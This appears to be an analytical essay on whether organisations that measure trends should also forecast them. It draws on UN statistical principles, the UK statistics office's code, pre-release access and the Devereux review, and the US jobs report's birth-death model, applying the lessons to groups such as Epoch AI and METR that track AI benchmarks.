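# Separating data production from forecasting: official statistics as a model for groups that track AI trends

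## What is being separated, and why it might matter

Official statistics, such as the unemployment rate and the consumer price index, are figures that public bodies produce under professional rules. These rules keep ministers from choosing the methods or making decisions about release. Governments also want forecasts of these figures. In some countries, the office that measures the economy also forecasts it. In others, the forecasts come from a separate institution or from a central bank that also has its own statisticians.

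Groups that track artificial intelligence (AI) now also produce both data and forecasts. Much of their data comes from AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, that researchers use to score AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system solves.

Epoch AI is a research organisation that maintains public databases on AI models and the chips and computing power behind them, and runs AI benchmarks itself. It also publishes extrapolations and forecasts of trends in these data. Grants and contracts fund its work. METR is a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do without human help. It is best known for the time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts a system will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR has also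 published estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles and where the trend would lead.

An AI trend group is an organisation that measures AI progress and also publishes extrapolations or forecasts of it. Official statisticians have plenty of experience with the question of whether one organisation should do both, but fewer agreed principles on it than one might expect.

### Statistics, forecasts and what lies between

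A data producer is the person, unit or organisation that collects, computes and publishes a measurement, such as an office that records shop prices every month and calculates an inflation rate from them. A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, such as "inflation will average 2.5% next year". Anyone can later score it against what happened.

A projection is a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held. A finance ministry might calculate public debt in 2050 assuming that tax rates and pension rules stay the same. It does not claim that they will, so a different debt figure in 2050 would not by itself show that the ministry had miscalculated. A nowcast is an estimate of the present from incomplete data, such as an estimate of this quarter's output from two months of retail sales.

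The nowcast shows that the line between statistics and forecasts is less clear than the terms imply. Official statistics already contain a good deal of estimation. The UN's regional commission for Europe, UNECE, publishes a model statistics law for countries to adapt, the *Generic Law on Official Statistics* (2016). It allows statisticians to fill gaps in their data with estimates, provided that they label as provisional any early figure they will later revise. The separation between statistics and forecasts therefore depends less on whether a figure is counted or modelled than on whether the events it describes have happened yet.

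UNECE defines official statistics as representative descriptions of a country's economic, demographic, social and environmental phenomena that comply with the professional principles and appear in a published statistical programme. The definition excludes figures from private bodies, and UNECE's *Explanatory notes to the Generic Law on Official Statistics* (2016) specifically mention private research institutes. Epoch AI and METR could follow every rule in the model law and still not produce official statistics, so they can only use the rules as an example.

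### Three separations that people run together

People who call for "independent" figures can mean different things. They may want to keep ministers away from statistics, so that no minister picks the method behind the jobs figures or holds them back until after an election. They may want to keep ministers away from forecasts, so that someone other than the finance minister decides how much growth the budget assumes. Several countries have created fiscal watchdogs for this purpose. These are public bodies, independent of ministers, that forecast or check the government's finances. Or people may want to keep statistics away from forecasts, so that those who compute the growth figure are not the ones who predicted it.

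None of these guarantees the others. A statistical office can be fully independent of ministers and still publish its own growth forecast, so that one organisation produces both the data and the forecast. If a finance ministry instead forecasts growth using an independent office's data, different institutions produce the data and the forecast, but a minister is responsible for the forecast.

AI trend groups don't answer to a minister, but a funder or a company whose system is being tested could have similar influence over them. UNECE's account of professional independence covers private interests as well as government authorities.

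### The core norm: keeping ministers away from statistics

The international rules are overwhelmingly about the first of these concerns, political control of data. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* are ten short statements that UNECE first endorsed in 1992 and the Assembly adopted in January 2014. Their preamble gives public trust as a reason for them. *The National Statistical Office*, a chapter of a UN Statistics Division handbook for people who run statistical systems, describes Principle 2 as a duty to choose methods "according to strictly professional considerations". The last five principles, which appear in the Uganda Bureau of Statistics' *Principles of Official Statistics*, cover confidentiality, publication of the statistical laws, coordination, international standards and cooperation between countries.

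The European Statistics Code of Practice, the standard for statistical authorities in the European Union, also begins with professional independence. One indicator in the 2017 revision, as reproduced by the UN Statistics Division, requires governments to appoint the heads of statistical offices transparently and on professional criteria only. It also requires the law to list the grounds for ending an appointment, which cannot include reasons that compromise professional or scientific independence.

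UNECE's model law turns the norm into specific rules. A chief statistician's term may end early only because of resignation, loss of citizenship, a court finding of incapacity, a criminal sentence or death. Producers alone decide on sources, definitions, methods and the timing and content of releases. Each must publish a release calendar, which lists in advance the dates and times when figures will come out. UNECE's reason, given in the explanatory notes, is that most attempts to violate statisticians' independence are attempts to stop the publication of figures that political actors dislike.

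The regional models differ on pre-release access, which means seeing a figure before the public does. UNECE wants none, and tells countries that insist on it to regulate it by law and limit it to a few hours. The UN's commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) issued a counterpart law, the *Generic Law on Official Statistics for Latin America* (2020). Under the *Explanatory notes to the Generic Law on Official Statistics in Latin America*, offices may send certain authorities a courtesy copy up to 12 hours before release, but the recipients are not allowed to reply.

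### What the UN texts contain on forecasts

None of the ten UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics mentions forecasts, and UNECE's model law has no article on them. Any argument that these texts bar statistical offices from forecasting must therefore rest on more general wording.

Some general wording in official statistics could support separating forecasting from data production. *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, an explanation of the principles from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), contains perhaps the strictest. It says producers should be free of conflicts of interest that arise from non-statistical work or from "certain statistical tasks outside official statistics". Forecasting could be such a task, though the sentence does not name any. UNECE's model law bars governments from giving the national office responsibilities that contradict the professional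 principles. But its example is maintaining administrative registers, which raises the concern that authorities would need records about identifiable people, and a forecast of national output does not raise that concern.

Other passages are more permissive. The UN Statistics Division's *The National Statistical System*, another chapter of the handbook, lists freedom from conflicts of interest among the conditions for a producer of official statistics, and the same condition allows a limited range of work that is "experimental, scenario-based, or internal". According to a footnote, statisticians should be responsible for concepts, methods and data quality, while people outside the statistical system should make the assumptions about policy and draw conclusions about what to do. This rule is workable for projections. For example, an office could calculate the pension bill under three retirement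 ages chosen by a ministry, and the ministry would be responsible for that choice. The rule is less helpful for forecasts, because forecasting is mostly a matter of choosing the most likely assumption.

UNECE advises statistical offices against opinion polls unless they foresee no harm to their credibility, but it gives no such warning about forecasts. The model law probably lets an office publish forecasts under a different label, since UNECE requires producers to distinguish official statistics clearly from anything else they release. The UN Statistics Division (2025) warns that poor statistics from bodies outside the official system can breed distrust of the national office. A failed forecast under the office's own name could presumably do the same, so the separate label has a practical purpose.

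Forecasters fall under the handbook's definition of a user. The UN Statistics Division counts anyone who reprocesses official data as a user, however sophisticated the methods, and places users outside the statistical system. A central bank or finance ministry can be both producer and user, but anyone it sends to the council that represents users must come from a department that uses statistics, not the one that produces them. The Division also wants a central bank's statistics department to be professionally independent of the bank's top management. These rules amount to a firewall, a barrier that keeps one part of an organisation from influencing or seeing early what another part produces, although nobody wrote them with forecasts in mind.

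### How a body that does both jobs could go wrong

The argument for a firewall between data and forecasts has to rest on how bias might arise. Bias can arise in at least four ways without anyone cheating.

An organisation that makes forecasts can let them influence what it chooses to measure. If it has predicted fast progress in AI programming, it has a reason to build new programming tests, where it expects scores to rise, and to stop maintaining a test of some less exciting skill. The data it publishes may then be misleading as a whole even if every figure is accurate. Official statisticians limit this risk by committing in advance to what they will publish. Under the model law, the national statistical office publishes a yearly programme of releases after receiving the opinion of a council of users, in which public-sector members are a minority.

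A group that both produces data and makes forecasts can also time its releases to favor its forecasts. It could hold a result that contradicts a forecast for another month of checks, but publish one that confirms it within days. Official statistics use release calendars to stop politicians from doing this, and UNECE's *Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Legislation* (2018) suggests fixing dates two to three months ahead. A calendar would constrain an in-house forecaster equally well, but that forecaster may still see the data before rival forecasters do. If forecasters are users, this early access is hard to reconcile with the rule that all users get official statistics at the same time.

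Forecasts can also bias the data more subtly, through revisions, which are changes to a published figure because of new data, a new method or a corrected error. Suppose a team has forecast growth of 3% and its first estimate is 2.2%. The team searches for missing returns from businesses, finds some, and revises the estimate to 2.6%. If the first estimate had been 3.1%, the team might have stopped looking. Each correction is genuine, but the series drifts towards the forecast because the team searches harder when an estimate is far from it.

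An outsider could test for this by checking whether revisions tend to move towards the forecast. The test is suggestive at best, because a good forecast may contain information that the first estimate lacked, and honest revisions would then move towards it too. UNECE's model law partly protects against the problem by requiring producers to announce major changes of method beforehand. In the notes, UNECE also asks them to recalculate older figures with the new method and to monitor their revisions.

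Finally, a body can settle its own forecasts with its own data. Settling a forecast means deciding, from a named source, whether it came true. Suppose that in January an organisation gives an 80% chance that some AI system will score at least 40% on its own 100-task test by December. In December the best system clearly solves 38 tasks and clearly fails 58. The other four results are in dispute. In two of them, the system found the answer a few seconds after the time limit. In the other two, the testing software crashed and the system finished after a restart.

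The scorers could reasonably make any of three rulings. If they reject all four runs, the score is 38% and the forecast fails. The forecast comes true if they accept all four, which gives 42%, or if they accept the restarts but reject the late answers, which gives exactly 40%.

Whether the runs count hardly affects the measurement, but it matters a great deal to the forecaster. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), with lower scores being better. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the runs count and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times worse, if they do not. When the people who rule on the runs also made the forecast, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the forecast influenced the ruling. UNECE's model law contains no rule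 for this, presumably because it describes offices whose figures settle other people's forecasts.

### The case for keeping the jobs together

The people who make a dataset know things about it that never reach the documentation. For example, they know that a jump in March came from a changed questionnaire, or that a low test score reflects a broken tool rather than a weak system. A forecaster who works with them hears about these problems in conversation, but one at another institution may not know about them and may extrapolate the jump as if it were a real change.

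The UN handbook supports this by analogy. The UN Statistics Division lists closeness to the subject-matter work, "organizational, physical, and intellectual", among the main advantages of placing statistical units inside ministries. It also accepts that teams organised around one subject build up specialised knowledge that improves the statistics, and reports that the most common objection to moving data processing out of such teams is a loss of quality. These passages concern policy work and the internal organisation of offices, so they show that distance has drawbacks, but not how large those drawbacks are for forecasting.

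Forecasters also catch errors in the data. Someone who expected 3% growth and sees 0.3% will check for a misplaced decimal point. In the standard model of statistical production that the UN Statistics Division describes, analysis and processing can run in parallel, because analysis may reveal that the data need more work. Forecasting is an unusually demanding form of analysis because forecasters must commit to a number before the data arrive. If they work elsewhere and see only the published figure, they can catch errors only after publication, when others may already have used the figure.

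This benefit and the danger of lopsided revision both come from checking surprising figures harder than expected ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an organisation can check results that please it just as hard. If it can, in-house forecasts improve the data. An organisation can go some way towards showing this by rechecking a random sample of unsurprising results along with the surprising ones.

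Separating forecasts from data production can also make bias harder to detect. Data producers have expectations whether or not they publish them. A statistician who privately thinks that growth is strong can bias a revision just as easily as one who has said so in print, and nobody will know to check. A published forecast tells outsiders which way the producer might be biased and lets them compare its questionable decisions with its stated view. Removing forecasts from the producer's website removes that evidence but may not change what the producer believes.

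Separation also costs more, because two organisations each need people who understand the same definitions and methods. The UN Statistics Division lists avoiding this duplication among the benefits of centralised statistics. It also warns that a statistical agency outside the main administration may find it harder to keep in regular contact with the departments that supply and use its data. Even a firewall within one organisation brings complications, and the Division advises that each producer should have enough regular statistical work to justify them. It gives a central bank's statistics department as an example of a unit that does. AI trend groups are tiny by comparison, and in a small team the person who best understands a measurement may be the only person able to forecast it.

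## The UK's statistics office and its code of practice

In the United Kingdom, the people who measure the economy and the people who forecast it work for different institutions. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles the main economic figures, such as inflation, unemployment and gross domestic product (GDP). The main official forecasts come from the Bank of England and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the country's fiscal watchdog. Both forecasters depend on ONS data.

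The ONS does publish projections in one field, population. The title *National population projections: 2022-based* identifies the figures as projections and gives the year they start from. The ONS also seems to release them under the same rules as its statistics. In January 2025, it gave outsiders early access to the projections and recorded this on its public list of exceptions to equal access, which also includes exceptions for crime and inflation figures.

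### Who does what under the 2007 Act

For most of the twentieth century the UK had no general statistics law, and many people distrusted official figures. HM Treasury's *Statistics* (1998), a consultation paper, cited a survey in which only one in four of the respondents who had heard of the Retail Prices Index, a measure of inflation, thought it was generally correct. Critics suspected ministers of subtle influence, for example over the definition of unemployment, but seldom accused them of changing numbers outright.

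The government responded with the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. The Act created a board, now called the UK Statistics Authority, that answers directly to Parliament. The Authority oversees the ONS and has a regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which judges whether official statistics comply with a code of practice.

The National Statistician and the Director General for Regulation are both executive members of the board. The National Statistician advises the government on statistics and has traditionally also run the ONS, which produces statistics. The Director General for Regulation leads the OSR and reports to the Authority's chair, independently of the National Statistician.

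In 2010 the Authority counted more than 200 bodies that produced official statistics. The ONS is the largest, but most official statistics come from the others, including government departments with their own statisticians. Each department has a Head of Profession for Statistics, who must apply the code while working in the same organisation as the minister's policy advisers.

### The working rules of the Code

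The Office for Statistics Regulation's current *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) has ten principles for anyone who works with data and ten more detailed standards for producers of official statistics. The standards contain most of the working rules.

Producers must keep a 12-month release calendar and, where possible, announce the exact date and time of each release four weeks ahead. The standard time is 9.30am on a weekday, and a producer needs the Director General's agreement to use another. Anyone who wants to move an announced date needs the approval of the Chief Statistician or Head of Profession and must explain the change publicly.

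Everyone gets free and equal access to the published figures. Before release, only people who produce the figures, check them, or have an operational need may see them. The producer must keep a list of those who see unfinished figures. Ministers' comments cannot appear in the statistical release itself.

The rules on methods require producers to explain how they made the figures, describe possible bias and warn users before changing a method or source in a way that will affect the results. Where possible, they must also supply a consistent back series (past figures recalculated on the new basis). Each organisation publishes a policy on revisions, and must release revisions and corrections as soon as it can and state their size and cause.

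The Chief Statistician or Head of Profession signs off methods, content and timing, and must also approve major revisions, new statistics and decisions to stop producing old ones. The OSR can accredit statistics that meet the standards and withdraw accreditation if they no longer do.

Like the calendar, the sign-off would restrain a producer with a forecast to defend, because it makes an inconvenient series harder to drop quietly. The revisions rule is weaker because it requires producers to explain their revisions, but not to check whether those revisions tend to move towards somebody's forecast.

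Forecasts mostly fall outside the standards, so a department's growth forecast can be exempt from the rules that govern its growth statistics. The Code places economic modelling under "wider analysis", along with research and management information. The OSR may investigate how public bodies use such work in public, but it does not regulate the content.

### Who saw the figures early

Under section 11 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*, the OSR's Code may not deal with pre-release access, which means seeing finished figures before they are published. Ministers set the rules for this access in Orders that Parliament approves.

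The UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics* (2010) reports that, under rules from 2002, ministers and officials could see market-sensitive figures 40.5 hours before the public, and other figures up to five working days before. It also reports that on 12 September 2006 Prime Minister Tony Blair told a trade union conference that unemployment would probably fall "tomorrow". His office had received the new figures the day before the speech. The National Statistician, Karen Dunnell, concluded that the remark had broken the code then in force.

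When Parliament debated the 2007 Act, the House of Lords voted to let the new board decide who could see figures before publication. The government refused, arguing that ministers have to answer for the figures as soon as they appear and may need to prepare for a market reaction. Opponents replied that early access lets ministers choose the most flattering presentation before anyone else can check it. The bill passed repeatedly between the two Houses until the Lords gave way in July 2007. The Order for UK-wide statistics then cut the limit on early access to 24 hours, while Scotland and Wales allowed five days.

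The Authority's review in 2010 found that departments gave early access to 32 of 33 sampled releases, to an average of 21 people each. It also found a loophole in the time limit, which covered only statistics in their final form. Officials who received drafts for quality checks could see them at any stage, and some of these officials then wrote the minister's briefing. The Authority recommended cutting the limit to three hours, but the government kept it at 24.

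The lists continued to grow, at least for the most important figures. About ten people had early access to GDP figures in 2006 to 2009, and around 50 did by 2015 to 2017. Full Fact's *421 officials wrongly given early access to trade figures* describes a release that went to hundreds of people who were not entitled to it. According to The Conversation's *In a victory against spin, ministers lose pre-release access to statistics*, 114 people had early access to labour market figures by 2017.

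Journalists then found signs that traders knew the figures too. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 207 UK data releases, reported by Business Recorder, found that government bond futures moved in the right direction before publication in 59.5% of cases. If the direction had been random, the chance of a result that far from half would have been less than 1%.

John Pullinger, then National Statistician, had already shortened the lists and the access period in March 2017. In *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* (2017), a letter of 15 June, he wrote that these changes had not worked and that early access would stop on 1 July. He cited damage to public trust as the reason and did not mention trading. The Authority's chair, David Norgrove, replied the same day in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017*, restating the Authority's view that ministers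 should not see figures before Parliament and the public.

Pullinger could do this without a change in the law because the Orders limit early access but do not require it. His decision covered only the ONS, however. The Department for Education's *Pre-release access list* (2017), dated three days after the ONS ban began, still allowed ministers and advisers up to 24 hours' early access. HM Treasury (2017) explained that some of its staff would continue to see public finance data early because the data came from systems they used for their daily work.

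The ONS ban also has exceptions, and most of them benefit forecasters. Of 45 entries on the ONS list between July 2017 and March 2026, 29 involve the Bank of England or the OBR. The Bank has received figures early when, for example, inflation data were due shortly before an interest-rate decision. The UK has therefore not fully reconciled equal access with the needs of official forecasters, but it publishes each exception, so rival forecasters can see who had early access and when.

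### Did prices stop moving early?

Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, used the 2017 ban to test whether early copies had been reaching traders. If they had, prices should have moved in the right direction just before releases until July 2017, and much less afterwards.

The data were prices of futures contracts on the pound against the dollar, at five-minute intervals from January 2012 to December 2019. For each release, the researchers calculated a surprise:

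surprise = (published figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation

The median forecast came from a survey of professional forecasters. Dividing by the standard deviation put inflation, retail sales and the other series on one scale. A regression then estimated how far the pound moved with the surprise in the 90 minutes before publication and in the five minutes after. Because the surprise is what the typical forecaster did not expect, a price that moves with it before publication suggests that some traders know more than the rest.

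Six of the ten UK releases in the study moved the pound. Four were ONS figures that officials used to see early: consumer prices, retail sales, industrial production and GDP. The other two were a private company's surveys of purchasing managers, which officials did not see early.

Before the ban, the pound began to drift ahead of three of the four ONS releases, all except GDP, in the direction that the data would move it. On average, 42% of the price movement for those three came before publication, and the drift became clear about half an hour before. For example, a one-standard-deviation surprise in retail sales moved the pound by about 0.22%, and roughly 0.10 percentage points of that came early. The pound showed no such drift before the private surveys.

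After July 2017, the drift before the four ONS releases fell by about 94%. The reaction at the moment of release grew by 32%, as one would expect if news that used to reach the market early now arrived on time. Over the same period, reactions to the two private surveys shrank and reactions to US releases fell by about 60%, so a general change in the currency market is unlikely to explain the stronger response to ONS figures. The researchers also tested for a break at the 2016 Brexit referendum and found none.

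The evidence after the ban is fairly thin, with about 30 observations per series and only two UK series for comparison. The figure of 94% may also be too high, because the researchers measured the later drift against a pattern estimated from the earlier data. Any such pattern contains noise that would not repeat, so some of the drift would probably have seemed to disappear even without a ban. This noise is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because a separate chart of average price movements, which does not reuse the old pattern, also shows a much smaller drift.

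The study also did not identify anyone who leaked. Some traders may have forecast better than the survey, perhaps with private data such as satellite images. Kurov and colleagues think leaks are more likely, because better forecasting would not have stopped when the ONS changed its rules. At least one case fits their explanation poorly. Business Recorder reported that in July 2017, after the ban had begun, the pound fell by more than half a cent in the minutes before inflation figures came out, though a single movement could easily be chance.

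The researchers also had some stake in the answer, because their own work had encouraged the reform they were evaluating. Kurov had carried out the Wall Street Journal's analysis, and according to a case study in REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, Sancetta's methods helped bring about the change in policy. Their stake is less of a concern because the outcome was a market price, which they did not produce and which others can obtain to repeat the test.

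On balance, the study is good evidence that the ban stopped most of the informed trading. It does not address whether early access ever led anyone to change a figure or how it was presented, which was the older worry about ministers.

### Using the Code outside government

Organisations outside government can adopt the Code voluntarily. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *TQV Voluntary Application Scheme* (2025) is open to charities, academics and companies, and nothing in its description would exclude an AI trend group. TQV stands for trustworthiness, quality and value, the Code's three headings. The office expects members to publish a statement of how they apply the principles, and its *Register of TQV Voluntary Application* lists the organisations that have done so.

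The scheme is small, with 43 voluntary adopters according to the Royal Statistical Society's response to a consultation on the new edition. A paper for the ISI World Statistics Congress put the number at more than 35 and described the adopters as a mix of local authorities, companies, think tanks and charities. Government bodies can also join for work that does not count as official statistics. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions' *TQV voluntary statement* covers the department's other analysis and management information.

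Members commit only to the ten principles, one of which is to be open about how, when and to whom they will release data. Official producers also commit to the standards, which include the 12-month calendar, the statistician's sign-off and advance notice of new methods. Members may consider these standards but need not follow them. A member could therefore have no release calendar and still meet its commitments, provided it was open about this.

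Enforcement is also weaker. The Office for Statistics Regulation says in *Voluntary application of the Code*, a page written for the previous edition, that it has no formal role in regulating voluntary adopters. A published statement still has some use, because critics can compare it with what the organisation does, but they can't appeal to the regulator if the organisation disagrees with them.

### The failures behind the Devereux review

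By 2023 the ONS had a strong code, legal independence and a ban on ministers seeing its figures before release. That October it suspended figures from the Labour Force Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate, after responses collapsed. Errors in other economic statistics followed, and in 2025 Sir Robert Devereux reviewed the office's performance and culture.

*Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* drew on more than 65 interviews, mostly with senior staff, and group sessions with another 150 people. Devereux concluded that the ONS's own performance had caused most of the well-publicised problems.

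The Labour Force Survey's collapse began with a budgeting mistake. The ONS had underspent in 2021–22, and to avoid a repeat it let some teams spend faster than their budgets for the next year allowed. They spent so fast that managers had to make cuts during the year across the whole organisation, including to household surveys, which had not overspent. With too few interviewers, the ONS removed a boost it had given the Labour Force Survey during the pandemic, and the survey failed almost immediately.

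Two other failures had more to do with old technology. Staff had reported a weakness in the trade statistics software as a quality risk, but nobody fixed it before it caused an error. In the producer price index, which tracks the prices that businesses charge, the code did not match the method statisticians had agreed. The code was in an older language and poorly documented, and nobody noticed the mismatch until the figures were wrong.

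Devereux traced these problems to the choices of senior leaders, who were interested in new methods and in subjects relevant to political debate, and gave less attention to the routine production of core figures. The ONS had secured £178 million over three years for one data-sharing programme, the Integrated Data Service, which analysts elsewhere in government have hardly used, while the teams behind the main economic statistics were stretched. Some leaders also dismissed the people who warned them, and many experienced managers left.

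The acting National Statistician, Emma Rourke, soon enlarged the ONS's executive committee, and the office published plans to improve its economic statistics and surveys on the same day as the review. Research Live's *Operational and governance reforms needed at ONS, says review* reported that the ONS admitted key economic statistics had fallen short of users' expectations on "quality and trustworthiness". Rourke then told MPs that the office was having to rebuild its ability to listen to staff concerns (Dunton, 2025, *Interim ONS perm sec acknowledges culture failings*).

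Devereux also recommended temporarily splitting the top job, so that an experienced manager could run the ONS while the National Statistician concentrated on statistics. The government and the UK Statistics Authority agreed, and the Cabinet Office (2025) began recruiting for the new post in July. The third recommendation was to reconsider the governance of the whole system, including the 2007 Act if necessary.

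### Did independence protect quality?

The 2007 Act protected the figures from political interference, the danger Parliament had in mind. None of the failures in Devereux's account involved a minister who wanted a better number. They arose within the statistics office, which was free to choose its own methods and priorities and sometimes chose badly. The Act can ensure that statisticians decide how to measure unemployment, but they also need enough interviewers to do it.

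Independence may have made things worse, because outsiders had less power to step in. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury can scrutinise the ONS but must respect its operational independence, so oversight depends heavily on the Authority's board, which needs accurate information from the office it oversees. Board members did raise concerns, and Devereux thinks stronger intervention earlier might have helped. But Devereux was reluctant to conclude that the model cannot work, since it had worked before under the same law. The review seems to me to support closer supervision of an independent office more than a return of ministers' influence.

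The ONS's experience also complicates the case for separating data from forecasts. The office had no economic forecast of its own to defend, but ambition and the search for funding still led it to neglect core statistics.

In-house forecasters might have noticed the faulty producer prices sooner, but they would have been less help with the trade figures. Staff already knew that the software behind those figures was weak and had reported it, but their managers did not act. Under the current Code, producers should raise funding concerns with senior leaders and report serious concerns about compliance to the Director General for Regulation. The second route matters more in a case like this because the Director General is outside the management that ignored the first warning.

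## The US monthly jobs report

On the first Friday of most months, at 8:30am Washington time, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes an estimate of how many jobs the country gained or lost in the previous month. The bureau is part of the Department of Labor. The president appoints its commissioner with the Senate's approval, and the rest of the staff are career officials.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't predict next month's job growth, and a separate programme produces its ten-year employment projections. But each monthly jobs figure contains a forecast, because the bureau has to estimate employment at businesses too new to be in its survey.

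### From payroll records to a first estimate

The report for October 2026, *The Employment Situation* (2026), draws on two surveys. The unemployment rate, 4.1%, comes from a survey of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau runs for the BLS. The number of jobs comes from the payroll records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which together have about 622,000 worksites and about 26% of all jobs outside farming. Each reports how many people it paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

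Analysts review the answers and follow up with respondents. They then work through the economy one narrow industry at a time, as Ryan Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve, describes in *Measuring Payroll Employment* (2026). For each industry they calculate how much employment grew at the worksites that answered in both the current month and the one before, and apply that growth to last month's total:

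jobs this month = jobs last month × growth ratio + birth-death forecast

Suppose an industry had 200,000 jobs in September, and the worksites that answered in both September and October grew from 50,000 employees to 50,250. The growth ratio is 1.005, which gives 201,000 jobs for October. If the bureau forecasts a net gain of 300 jobs from businesses opening and closing, the estimate is 201,300. Finally, the bureau removes seasonal changes that recur every year, such as the hiring of school staff in autumn.

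The bureau estimated a gain of 165,000 jobs for October 2026. Its 90% confidence interval for a monthly change is about plus or minus 122,000, so the interval for October ran from about 43,000 to 287,000.

Many businesses answer the survey late, so the bureau revises each month's figure in the following two months. It first estimated that the US added 29,000 jobs in September 2026, then raised the estimate to 60,000. In December it cut the September figure to 3,000 and the October figure to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automatic tracker of the bureau's data.

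### The forecast inside the data

A new business cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee. Closures are hard to identify because businesses that close usually stop responding, and so do many businesses that are still open. The bureau accounts for openings and closures in two steps.

In the first step, it treats closed businesses as if they were still open. It leaves worksites that stop responding to the survey out of the growth calculation, which has the same effect as assuming that they grew at the industry's average rate. If a restaurant with 20 employees closes while employment in its industry grows by 1%, the estimate still includes 20.2 jobs there. These extra jobs stand in for jobs at new businesses that the survey hasn't yet captured. This works fairly well because openings and closures tend to rise and fall together, and it accounts for most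 of the jobs gained and lost through them.

New businesses usually create more jobs than this first step allows for. The second step, the net birth-death model, forecasts the difference. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the bureau starts with a near-complete count of jobs from the unemployment insurance tax records that employers file with their states. It then recalculates past employment as the survey would have estimated it, leaving out new businesses and counting jobs at closed ones as if they still existed.

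If the full count grew by 5,000 jobs in some past month and the recalculated version grew by 4,200, the first step would have missed 800 jobs. The bureau calculates this difference for every month over five years. Because the tax records take six to nine months to arrive, a time-series model extrapolates the current month's difference from the past differences and their seasonal pattern.

For most of its history the model used only past data, so it adjusted slowly when the economy changed direction. Since the estimates for January 2026, the bureau has also included the growth rate in the current month's survey, as it reports in *CES Net Birth-Death Model*. Decker notes that random noise in the survey may now also affect the forecast and so count twice.

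The model's forecasts can make up a large share of reported job growth. For October 2026, the model contributed 412,000 jobs to a total increase of 1,023,000 before seasonal adjustment. Neither number is comparable with the headline gain of 165,000, which is seasonally adjusted. Decker found that the forecasts made up more than 70% of the private-sector job growth that the bureau first published for the year to March 2025.

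The bureau publishes after the month has ended, so the model's estimate is strictly a nowcast. But the bureau calls it a forecast, and anyone can check its accuracy once the tax records arrive. If the bureau dropped the model, it would still be forecasting, because adding nothing amounts to a forecast of zero, which would usually have been too low.

Several of the bureau's practices reduce the risk that the forecast will bias the data. It publishes the forecasts for each sector with the jobs figures and does not change them in the two monthly revisions, so nobody can adjust the model to offset disappointing late survey responses. Once a year it also publishes what the model should have predicted. The bureau calculates this itself, but from records that employers file for tax purposes, which gives outsiders more reason to trust the result.

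### How tax records changed the figure for March 2025

Each year the bureau replaces its estimate of March employment with a near-complete count from tax records. Statisticians call this a benchmark revision, a term unrelated to AI benchmarks. In *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (9 September 2025), the bureau expected to lower its figure for March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%.

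The final revision, published in February 2026, was 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, according to the bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The average over the previous ten years was 0.2% in either direction. The preliminary estimate of 911,000 was therefore 49,000 too large. Some accounts give the final figure as 898,000, but that number is seasonally adjusted and the preliminary estimate was not.

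The bureau spreads the correction evenly over the 12 months up to March. The March 2025 correction lowered each monthly change from April 2024 to March 2025 by about 72,000 jobs (862,000 ÷ 12), before seasonal adjustment. The tax records thus correct the level of employment but not its month-to-month pattern. If the survey wrongly showed a strong July and a weak August, most of that error stays in the series permanently.

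For the months after March 2025, the bureau applied the survey's growth rates to the lower starting level and recalculated the birth-death forecasts. Altogether, it cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report*.

Decker attributes only 14% of the private-sector revision to the birth-death model, which had seemed a likely cause. Most of the rest had two causes. Businesses had reported more employees to the survey than in their tax records, and businesses that did not answer the survey had done worse than those that did.

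The figure of 14% makes the model look a little too good, because it is based on forecasts that the bureau had already updated in early 2025 with a new method. The update made them more accurate by over 200,000 jobs. Still, the model's share of the error averaged 82% in the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, so the model seems to have improved while the survey has got worse. Most of the error in March 2025 came from the survey, so a rule against forecasting in statistical offices would not have prevented it.

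### Who sees the figures the evening before

The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, set the rules for publication in 1985 in Statistical Policy Directive No. 3. The directive covers 36 major economic statistics, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Agencies must publish each of them on a date fixed in advance, and the bureau has announced dates for its jobs reports up to December 2027.

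The directive is partly meant to prevent early access to information that could move markets (federal notice reproduced by Justia, 2008). White House economic officials are an exception. They receive the jobs figures on Thursday afternoon, sign agreements to keep them confidential and write a summary for the president, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures*. Britain's Office for National Statistics ended this kind of routine access for ministers in 2017.

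The directive also bars executive branch officials from releasing or commenting on the figures before publication, and from commenting in public until at least 30 minutes afterwards (Fortune, 2026). This gives the public some time to read the statistics before politicians start to interpret them. The current version of the directive dates from 2024, according to *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, a federal list of statistical rules.

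The wait used to be an hour. When the Office of Management and Budget proposed cutting it to 30 minutes, AEAStat, the American Economic Association's committee on economic statistics, replied that the proposal hardly discussed the trade-offs and did not show that 30 minutes would be enough.

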